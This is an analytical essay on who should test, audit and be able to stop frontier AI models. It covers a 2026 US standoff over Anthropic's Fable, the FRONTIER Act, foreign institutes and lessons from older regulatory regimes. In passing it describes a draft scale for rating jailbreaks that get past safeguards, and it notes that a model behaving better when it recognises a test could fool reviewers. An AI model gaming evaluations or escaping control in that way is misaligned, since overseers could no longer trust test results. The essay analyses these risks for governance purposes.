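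Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The June order had invited developers to cooperate, and the export letter gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to do so.

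The Commerce Secretary stopped Fable first, and only then did CAISI, the department's own testing body, help to establish whether the repair was good enough. A quick test beforehand might have shown whether Fable gave attackers anything that older models did not. A government might reasonably act before testing if an attack could start within hours, but nobody has published evidence that this was such a case.

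### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, news broke that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Neither office has a general power to license software.

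OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It agreed to release the model first to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Customers needed government clearance before using the model, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported. OpenAI said this was not its preferred way to release models.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a person familiar with the talks said that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch two days later. A White House official rejected that description in a statement added to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the companies decided the timing and that any testing was voluntary.

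### Was this licensing?

Dean Ball, whose plan for private governance influenced California's SB 813, thought the June order had in effect created an involuntary licensing regime. He had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. His Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's official or unofficial view, so he evidently had a connection to the company, which stood to gain from a faster release.

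Ball agreed that the dangers were serious enough to justify government action, but he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The tests were secret, senior officials had little experience with frontier AI, and CAISI's staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the crisis. He expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a safety standard.

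He also thought delay would be unusually damaging, because a developer earns back much of the cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up, and learns from ordinary users which safeguards are too strict or too weak. Limiting a model to a few approved companies would also give the most powerful organisations an advantage over everyone else.

His forecast of constant refusals was wrong. Both models were on general release by 9 July, before the government had published any standard. But his point about criteria still holds, because a third developer could not have learned from either case what evidence would be enough.

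The administration's account is more convincing for GPT-5.6 than for Fable. OpenAI received a request that it could legally have refused, but refusing would have been a considerable risk, because a competitor had just lost its newest products after reportedly declining a similar request. Anthropic had no choice, because Lutnick's letter required a licence in the ordinary legal sense, although it was an export licence and not one for AI models in general.

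The companies have started to write some of the missing criteria. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to rate a jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. The draft asks four things:

1. How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
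4. How easily could somebody find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and Commerce something more specific to argue about in June. It would not determine what score justifies withdrawing a model from its users, and companies whose products are at stake should not decide that alone.

### What the September accord left open

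The White House Accord of 29 September made the developers' promises more uniform but created no power to stop a model. Each of the six signatories agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the voluntary accord, the Associated Press reported.

The companies are still developing the standards, so an auditor could begin work before anyone has decided what counts as a failure. If the auditor found a serious problem and the developer released the model anyway, the auditor could object or resign. The government would then have to rely on a request or an export control, as it did in June.

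### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would replace some of this improvisation with a procedure. Obernolte presents it as protection from catastrophe and "clear rules of the road" for developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The table compares the bill with the two instruments the government used in June.

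| | June executive order | Export letter to Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | NSA and other agencies, in classified tests | Nobody published one | A Commerce under secretary sets minimum rules, and private assessors propose their own methods |
| Who evaluates? | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | CAISI tested the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls | Licensed private assessors, for the largest developers |
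| Who can block? | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what test? | None for blocking | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| What appeal? | None provided | A lawsuit | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court |

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving publicly unavailable help with certain weapons, carrying out serious harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition leaves room for argument because it sets no threshold for how likely the incident has to be.

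A developer would not need permission to release a model. It would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the time of release, and the largest companies would also have to retain a licensed assessor. The assessor would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back a bad report, as it could under California's law.

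The bill would protect assessors from lawsuits unless somebody can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. French courts, by contrast, held TÜV Rheinland liable over the PIP implants. Immunity might persuade more organisations to become assessors, but it would leave licence revocation by the under secretary as the main penalty for careless work.

One politician, the Secretary, would still make the most important decisions. The Secretary would appoint the under secretary and would have to consult that official before stopping a model, but could ignore the advice. A stop order would need a technical assessment only if Commerce had already published relevant methods, and even then a temporary order could come before the assessment.

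The bill would nevertheless fix several faults of the June letter. An order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the restriction and, where possible, a repair. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days of issuing it and answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could lead to prison.

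It would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not stop another Fable letter, because Commerce could again cite the risk of diversion to a foreign intelligence service as its reason. A request like the one to OpenAI would also be hard to prevent, since a developer that wants good relations with the government is unlikely to challenge it in court.

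Another weakness is that the under secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass a new law before the Secretary could use the emergency power against them.

### Other proposals for who should decide

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the final decision to a federal judge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the FAA-style agency that Dario Amodei has called for would be stronger and could block a release from its first day. An agency could also employ people who test models every week, whereas a judge would have to rely on evidence from others.

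Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and make them comply by controlling their access to frontier models and markets. The forum could reach developers that an American agency cannot, but only after several governments had agreed on the standards.

Lieu and Moran's bill would give the shutdown decision to the Department of Homeland Security. This would place the decision close to the people at CISA who respond to cyberattacks, but separate it from CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department. The two departments would need a fast way to share test results.

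### One dangerous model under two bills

In a hypothetical case, both bills have become law. On 1 March, an assessor discovers that a model already on sale can break into hospital networks without human help. The assessor thinks an attack could kill more than 50 people.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor has until 4 March to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In this case, the Secretary decides that the danger is too urgent and explains why in writing. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it on 5 March.

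The order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. The developer therefore cannot avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

The developer has until 15 March to ask for a hearing. Commerce then has 30 days to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges the first appeal. The provisional order expires by 19 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order can last up to 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

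A court can review the Secretary's order on ordinary grounds only once the order is final. Before that, it can hear only a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it violates the Constitution. The court would decide whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, without retesting the model, and the order would normally stay in force during the review.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could force the model offline. If it applied on 5 March and the judge ruled on 19 March, hospitals would be exposed for two more weeks unless the developer withdrew the model voluntarily. Most developers probably would in such a clear case, because they would not want to explain the delay after an attack. The difficult cases are those where the developer sincerely believes the assessor is wrong.

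If the assessor is wrong, the FRONTIER Act does more damage. A harmless model could be off the market for more than six weeks before an ordinary court challenge, while Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks. A better law might combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act at once but requiring a judge, advised by independent technical experts, to confirm the order within a week. The experts would need access to the model and the evidence from the first day, or the judge would have little choice but to accept the government's account.

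### Congress after the November elections

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House received the bill on 23 July and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. As of early September, the record showed no further action.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected in November takes office. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Its text may change, including the part that overrides state laws.

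Until Congress acts, the government has the same tools it had in June. It may use them more carefully, because officials and developers have now been through two disputes. But that depends on who holds office, so developers cannot count on it when planning a release.

### Britain's institute can test only by consent

Britain has separated testing from enforcement. Its AI Security Institute, part of a government department, is a strong testing body, but no statute gives it power over developers, so it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a company.

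Developers often cooperate anyway. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic let the British institute, the US government and several private groups look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic says outside and internal testers together spent thousands of hours on this. A company has less reason to be guarded with testers who cannot punish it, so they may see unfinished models and learn about problems early enough for the developer to fix them.

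But the developer can also refuse. When Anthropic withheld a model from British testing, the institute had no legal way to obtain it. Under a system that relies on consent, officials may get better access to the models developers are comfortable showing than to the ones they most need to see.

Even the developer's consent may not be enough. The June export letter applied to foreign persons everywhere, so on its face British government testers also needed an American licence to use Fable or Mythos. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force the American government to allow the test. If the American government refused, the developer would have to keep the model out of the British market.

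On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government's update on its AI plans had listed no bill for frontier models. A regulator could have the power to compel testing, which Britain's institute lacks, but Parliament would have to decide whether to make the institute part of it. Merging them would put the experts next to the people who issue orders, but it could also make developers less open and subject the institute to an ordinary regulator's slower hiring and lower pay.

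### Australia's plan for two bodies

Australia announced a plan on 10 November for a technical institute and a separate regulator that can impose penalties. This would give Australia the enforcement power that Britain lacks while keeping enforcement separate from testing. The institute could concentrate on finding out what models can do, and a developer that disputed a penalty would at least face a different body from the one that had tested its model.

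If the institute has to tell the regulator everything, developers may treat its staff as investigators and give them as little as possible. But if it can pass on nothing without permission, the regulator could miss a danger that another part of government already knows about. The FDA and the NIH's gene therapy committee had this problem in the 1990s, when the FDA held reports of serious side effects that the committee never saw.

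The law could require the institute to report a short list of findings, such as that a model can carry out a major cyberattack or that a developer has concealed a failed test. Other results could stay confidential while the developer fixed the problem. The regulator would also need the power to require a test, because the institute would otherwise depend on developers' consent, as Britain's does.

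Each body also needs its own experts. A regulator that can't understand the institute's results will either follow the institute's advice automatically or hesitate when a developer hires specialists to dispute the results. Australia could limit this duplication by moving staff between the two bodies for fixed periods and keeping a small technical team at the regulator. That team should be able to tell when the evidence is too weak to support a ban, and when a developer is asking for more tests mainly to gain time, but it would not have to repeat every evaluation.

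## What the cases share, and how they held up when the technology changed

The table below compares five older regimes and five arrangements for frontier AI on the same five questions, and the answers differ greatly. The federal row describes what American officials did in 2026, because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The industry body is the one Thomas proposes.

| Arrangement | Who sets acceptable risk? | Who writes the technical rule? | Who checks? | Who checks the checker? | Who can order a stop? |
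|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors | The profession, through boards and courts | Private examiners and accreditors | The same bodies, then the state board | Legislatures and courts | The state board |
| US company auditors | The auditor, who decides what is material | FASB for accounts, the PCAOB for audits | Private audit firms | The PCAOB, under the SEC | The PCAOB or the SEC |
| US aircraft | The FAA, in numbers | The FAA | The manufacturer's delegates and the FAA | The FAA | The FAA |
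| EU medical devices | The manufacturer, subject to review | CEN and CENELEC | A notified body | National authorities, with EU teams | The notified body or a national authority |
| US recombinant DNA | NIH, on expert advice | NIH, on expert advice | Local biosafety committees | NIH | NIH, by withdrawing grants |
| EU AI Act, for models | The developer, subject to review | Independent experts, in a code | The developer and evaluators it hires | The AI Office, which can run its own tests | The Commission |
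| Proposed US industry body | Its board, unless the supervisor objects | Its staff and committees | Its examiners | A government supervisor | The body before release, the supervisor after |
| California's IVOs | The developer and its assessor | The assessor | The assessor, if the developer hires one | A state agency | Nobody, under these laws |
| US federal practice, 2026 | Officials, case by case | The NSA and others, in secret | CAISI, mostly by agreement | No outside body | The Commerce Secretary, through export controls |
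| Britain's institute | The developer | The institute, without legal force | The institute, by consent | No outside body | Nobody, under AI law |

Only the FAA expresses acceptable risk as a number. In three of the five AI arrangements, the developer decides at least part of what counts as acceptable.

In four of the five older regimes, the organisation under scrutiny pays, employs or houses whoever makes the first check. The exception is medicine, where would-be doctors pay to sit their examination but cannot choose an easier examiner. So who chooses the checker probably matters more than who pays, which fits the results of the Gujarat trial.

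Every older regime also has a body that supervises the checker. These supervisors usually had enough legal power but too little information. The FAA, for example, could have refused the MAX's software, and the German authority could have questioned TÜV's certificates for PIP. Most of the AI arrangements provide too little legal power and too little information for this kind of supervision.

A medical board or the FAA can stop an activity by withdrawing a permission granted earlier. Almost nobody needs permission to release an AI model, so an official who wants to stop a developer has to find some other legal ground, as the Commerce Department did with export rules. An AI regulator that supervises only a few developers would also need penalties short of shutting one down, like the production cap that the FAA put on Boeing.

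### Why several regulators can be harder to capture

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives a formal economic argument for dividing authority. It models regulators who will hide what they know about a company if the company offers them enough in return. The state can keep a regulator honest by making an honest report worth more to the regulator than the company's best offer. Splitting the work among several regulators lowers the offer that the state has to beat.

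This happens because each regulator knows only part of the company's business, as Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) explain in *The Public Management of Risk*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants a testing agency to hide a failed test. Silence is worth $10 million to the developer if its security record is clean, but only $4 million if a security problem is going to delay the release anyway. An agency that handles both testing and security knows whether there is such a problem, and can hold out for $10 million when there isn't. An agency that only tests doesn't know, so it may settle for $4 million, which the developer would pay in either case, rather than risk having a demand for $10 million refused. The state then needs to offer only a little over $4 million, instead of $10 million, for an honest report.

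In practice, favours are usually future jobs, easy relations or political support rather than cash, but the same logic applies as long as the regulators hold different information and answer to different people. The older cases often didn't meet that condition. Before 2002, several bodies oversaw American auditors, but the profession paid for most of them. In frontier AI, the testers, auditors and officials may all hope to work for the same few developers.

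In the theory, barriers to sharing information prevent two regulators from working out what their silence is worth, but also prevent them from comparing accident reports. During the gene therapy trials, the FDA's confidentiality kept NIH's committee from comparing reports with the agency.

Hiriart and colleagues therefore consider a different split, in which one body checks a company before any accident and another investigates afterwards. Both assess how careful the company was. If a single agency does both jobs, it can spread small favours over a long relationship, and these are easier to hide than large ones. If another body investigates the accident, an inspector who overlooked a problem risks exposure along with the company. In the model, this split also makes it worthwhile to investigate more often.

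Hiriart and colleagues give two examples. Canada's transport department set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines and investigated their crashes until the government created a separate board for the investigations. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, merged the office that gave its nuclear sites guidance on safety with the office that oversaw them. Hiriart and colleagues think this merger was probably a mistake.

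Among the older cases, aviation has the clearest split between regulator and investigator. The FAA regulates, while the NTSB investigates accidents, and the NTSB found that the FAA's own oversight contributed to the door plug accident. None of the five AI arrangements has an equivalent separate investigator. The AI Office would have to investigate incidents involving models it already supervises, and might have to explain why it had not acted earlier.

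Separation has drawbacks in these models too. Hiriart and colleagues cite earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny, in which several corrupt officials each demand their own bribe and together take more than one would. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) finds that having two regulators reduces the profit a company makes from knowing more than they do, but also makes the regulated activity less efficient. He argues that governments use several regulators because governments have limited ability to bind themselves to a policy. The economic case for division is thus strongest where capture is the main danger, and weaker where the regulators are honest but short of staff.

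### Regulators that work through somebody else

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual picture of a regulator and a company. An intermediary, such as a certifier or auditor, stands between them and does part of the regulator's work. Regulators turn to intermediaries for staff, expertise, independence and legitimacy that they may lack themselves.

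Regulatory bodies often have some of these four qualities but lack others. Boeing's delegates had the numbers and expertise, but not the independence. The residents who examined Harvard's laboratory plans in 1976 had independence and local legitimacy, but had to acquire expertise in a few months. Accounting firms have plenty of staff and skill, but the PCAOB exists because their independence is in doubt. An IVO in California would need the first three qualities. It would have little legitimacy if it also decided how much risk the public should bear, because nobody elected it.

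In *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), the same three scholars stress that it matters who selects intermediaries and how. Many of the companies in the table choose or employ their own checkers, though the European Commission will assign notified bodies to a few AI systems.

An intermediary can also become too powerful for the regulator. Kruck (2017) studies credit rating agencies, whose power he calls arguably excessive and surprisingly persistent. Financial regulators had built the agencies' ratings into their rules, for example on how much capital banks must hold, so they could not easily do without the agencies even after the ratings failed in 2008. A government could become just as dependent on AI evaluators if only one or two qualified.

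### Backups and chains

Martin Landau, a political scientist, defended overlap between agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because its other controls could compensate. Landau thought that administrators, who tend to treat two offices with the same job as waste, were removing a backup when they cut one.

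Landau took the argument from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable computer out of unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes a passage in which Landau writes that each added backup multiplies a system's reliability, so a modest amount of duplication can achieve a great deal. Duplication also matters because an agency with no rival may never learn that it was wrong. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau as warning that in an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts, "error could not be detected".

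Most rows in the table name several bodies, and most of these bodies are closer to links in a chain than to backups, because each does a different job that the others rely on. Chains get less reliable as they get longer. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, and the whole process works only 36.6 per cent of the time. If five bodies each did their part of a regulator's work properly nine times out of ten, all five would do so in only 59 per cent of cases.

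This is a bit too pessimistic, because one body can sometimes make up for another's mistake. But it explains how PIP could sell unapproved implants for more than seven years with a certifier, a supervising authority and several national health agencies above it. Each body had a different job and different records, and none repeated another's work. Real duplication is rare in these cases. The best example is the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat, and the two reviews of gene therapy trials are a partial one.

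### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer misses 20 per cent of dangerous models. A second reviewer with the same miss rate checks the same models, and either can block a release. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 per cent of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2).

Suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they share. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, both reviewers miss the same 100. Each also misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine, and these mistakes are unrelated, so both miss about 11 of the 900 (900 × 1/9 × 1/9). In total, both miss about 111 models, or 11 per cent, which is nearly three times as many as if all their mistakes were unrelated.

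A third reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce the total only from 111 to about 101. Reviewers without that blind spot would help far more.

Engineers have learned from accidents that backups can fail together when something affects all of them at once. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers. On its first flight, in 1996, a number too large for the software shut down both within milliseconds of each other. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, an event considered so unlikely that pilots learned to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines once the plane was out of the ash.

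AI reviewers could easily share a blind spot. They may rely on the same public tests, use the same model to grade answers, or have learned the work at the same company. A model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better could fool all of them.

Downer also notes that a system with backups needs something to decide which part has failed, and that this decision-maker often has no backup. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be the Commerce Secretary, who could ignore an assessor's warning. Downer's other point is that backups can fail unnoticed while nobody is using them. The FAA raised this problem in 1995 about a reserve part in the 737's rudder control. Similarly, a legal power that no official has ever used, such as the Commission's power to recall a model, may turn out to lack the staff or procedures it needs.

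More reviewers also make more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe models and either can block a release, the two together will block 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), provided these mistakes are unrelated. Other voting rules give different results:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, and either can block | 4% | 19% |
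| Two reviewers, and both must agree to block | 36% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, and the majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Von Neumann proposed majority voting to handle errors in computers. A majority vote among three reviewers misses fewer dangers and raises fewer false alarms than a single reviewer, but it requires three competent teams and still misses more dangers than two reviewers who can each veto.

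Whether a second veto is worth having depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 are. One reviewer would miss 10 of them and wrongly block 95 safe models. A second veto would reduce the misses to 2 but raise the wrongful blocks to about 180. For each additional dangerous model it caught, it would block about 11 more safe ones, or about 19 with the shared blind spot. That could be acceptable if a dangerous model might kill thousands of people, but not if it might cause a few bad hiring decisions.

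The calculation also assumes that a second reviewer doesn't change how hard the first one works. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) notes that earlier studies took each agency's behaviour as given. In Ting's model, agencies have their own preferences and choose how much effort to make, so each may leave the hard work to the other. If both reviewers relaxed until each missed 45 per cent of dangers, the pair would do no better than one careful reviewer who missed 20 per cent. One way to limit this is to keep reviewers from seeing each other's results until both have reported, and to record who missed what.

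### How long the rules took to change

The cases also allow a rough comparison of speed. Some of the times below run from a scandal to a new law, and others cover only the drafting, so small differences mean little. The last column shows how many times something that doubles every four months would double in each period.

| Instrument | Example | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after Enron corrected its accounts | 8 months | 2 |
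| Statute | EU device regulation, after inspectors found PIP's gel | 7 years | 21 |
| Professional examination | US civil engineering specifications | 5 to 7 years | 15 to 21 |
| Formal standard | ISO, the main international standards body | 18 to 36 months | 4.5 to 9 |
| Formal standard | EU standards for high-risk AI | Over 3 years, unfinished | More than 9 |
| Expert guidelines | NIH's recombinant DNA rules | About 2 years between revisions | 6 |
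| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models | Under 10 months | About 2.5 |
| Supervised industry rule | NERC, on cold weather, without an early order | 10.5 years | 31 |
| Supervised industry rule | NERC, on physical security, under a deadline | 90 days to propose | Less than 1 |
| Test suite | Classified cyber tests under the June 2026 order | 60 days allowed | Half |

Current estimates suggest that the length of the tasks the best AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them, doubles about every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), said that task length was doubling roughly every four months.

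If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 512 during a three-year rule revision. Models that could handle one-hour tasks when the committee first met could handle 512-hour tasks, or nearly 13 working weeks, when it finished. A doubling time of 4.2 months gives a factor of about 380, and one of seven months gives only 35. Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years.

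A 512-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not imply a 512-fold increase in danger. A model might need only a minute to give some kinds of dangerous help, such as the missing step in making a toxin, and safeguards may improve. The increase matters to a regulator mainly because it makes tests obsolete. A test made up of one-hour tasks would be a poor measure of what a model can do when it works for weeks.

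The times in the table depend more on whether somebody could force the drafters to finish than on the kind of rule, as the two NERC rows and the 2020 emergency telemedicine waivers show.

In the older cases, most major tightening of rules followed a public disaster: Enron and WorldCom, the PIP implants, the MAX crashes, the 2003 blackout. The main exception is the 1976 guidelines, since scientists asked for strict rules before anyone had come to harm. Regulators found it easier to loosen rules. NIH did so three times in six years as evidence came in, and the EU repeatedly postponed its device deadlines under pressure from shortages. A regulatory system for AI that tightens only after a disaster would repeat the usual pattern and make little use of early warnings from evaluators.

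Writing rules faster would not have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA did not treat a software revision as a major change, and even a new rule has no effect if nothing triggers it.

### Settled and unsettled questions

Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the technical work by how well people understand the problem. They would give standards bodies the well-established issues, which they call "trailing-edge". Newer organisations, such as AI security institutes and industry consortia, would handle "leading-edge" issues, where methods are still changing.

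Roberts and Ziosi base this on standards bodies' need for consensus, which is hard to reach before experts agree on the facts. Efforts to include more people have slowed these bodies further, because newcomers join late and reopen questions that the committee had nearly settled. One of the 50 experts they interviewed estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO has faster procedures that let outside organisations submit a finished document, but they think that even these are slow for AI and give companies more chance to slip in provisions that suit them.

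Under their division, a formal standard might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, record the results and keep the testers apart from the product team. The standard could last for years, while a technical specification from a security institute would name the tests to run and could change every few months. A traditional product needs no second layer. Once a standard gives the dimensions and strength of a shipping container, for example, a manufacturer can build and test one.

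A more agile group displaced the traditional standards bodies for the internet, but Roberts and Ziosi reject this as a precedent for letting the newer organisations take over completely in AI. Internet companies had their own reasons to cooperate, because their networks couldn't connect without common technical rules. AI models work without a shared safety standard, so cooperation needs pressure from governments or customers. Formal standards bodies already have links to regulators and certification schemes that can supply it.

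The proposal seems sensible, though its evidence is narrow. The interviews concerned bias in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that the case represents every kind of AI risk. Somebody also has to decide when a question is settled enough to hand over. The newer institutes are closer to developers, which helps them work quickly but makes their independence more doubtful. They also rarely work with the standards bodies. The consortium MLCommons has a formal link to the international AI standards committee, but the government institutes' links appeared weak.

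### Choosing a public or a private auditor

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues ask which AI audits the government should do itself. They studied nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, accounting, medical software and nuclear plant cybersecurity. They treat developing the audit method, collecting the evidence and judging it as separate jobs, because different bodies may do each.

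Their method also has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is great, the risk is poorly understood, the auditor will see sensitive information, or a developer's claims are expensive to verify.
2. Ask who has, or could quickly build, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
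3. Match the audit to an auditor. Critical audits go to a public body or to experts it appoints, and less critical ones can go to firms that the developer selects.

A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is critical by every criterion, especially if the testers can examine the model's internal workings. Stein and colleagues would have a public body take part directly in such a test. A private firm could give the model a standard set of multiple-choice questions, which requires no access to its internal workings. A private firm could also conduct most audits of a developer's management and security, for which other industries have established methods.

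Applying this to the table would take the most dangerous tests away from California's IVOs and an industry body's examiners. Britain's institute has the right kind of staff for these tests, but it lacks the guaranteed access that Stein and colleagues consider essential.

They also estimate how many people a public body would need by scaling the staff of comparable American regimes to an AI industry with annual revenue of $25 billion, about the size of the US industry in 2024. Scaling from aviation gives 600 to 900 people, from medical devices 100 to 200, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. The EU's unit for models had 36 staff in July 2026.

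Stein and colleagues say these figures are rough. They use the length of international standards as one sign of how well an industry understands its risks, and the number of news results as a measure of public concern. More importantly, they describe which bodies do the auditing today but don't measure whether it works. They class aviation as a regime in which public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. The FAA does have that role in law, but Boeing's delegates did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. A government that copied the official division of work could copy its weaknesses too. The method is still useful for deciding which audits to take away from developers first, because its questions about harm and secrecy make sense even if the staffing numbers are wrong.

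### The case for one agency

Many of the failures in these cases happened between organisations, as with PIP's records and the reports of side effects in gene therapy. A single agency could keep all such information in one place, act on it without referring the case elsewhere, and take the blame if it did nothing.

The usual reason for using outsiders, high volume, is also missing in frontier AI. Europe's device certifiers and FINRA each deal with thousands of products or firms. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and the tighter constraint on overseeing them is the supply of skilled testers.

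Stein and colleagues assume that investigating a single threat in depth could take up to a dozen auditors. Testing a model for four threats, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, could therefore take up to 48 people. At that maximum, an agency with 100 specialists could examine two models at once, while none of three organisations with 33 each could fully examine one. Since the specialists would have similar training and methods, the three organisations might not be independent enough to justify the duplication.

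Aviation also supports this argument. The FAA holds more of the five powers than any other body in the older cases, and American airline travel has been very safe.

Even as a single agency, the FAA delegated much of its work to Boeing, and the details of MCAS were scattered among different groups within the agency. A law can put everyone in one agency without making them share information. A single AI agency might also come to rely on developers, and do so less openly than a system that names and licenses its outside checkers.

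A single agency would also put one person in charge. Fable 5 went offline because one Cabinet member signed a letter, and no other body had to agree. The same arrangement could keep a dangerous model on the market if the person in charge wanted it there. Separate bodies offer some protection, but even legally separate bodies offer less if one official can replace all their leaders. The SEC, for example, replaced the leaders of the PCAOB.

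Several bodies can also share specialists without merging all their functions. They could use one testing laboratory, as long as each received the results directly and could ask for a test to be repeated. There is a strong case for keeping testing, incident reports and emergency orders in one agency, because all three depend on getting information to the right person within hours or days. The case is much weaker for accident investigations and appeals, where the agency would be judging its own decisions. Neither needs a large permanent testing staff, so the agency would lose few of its experts if another body took them over.
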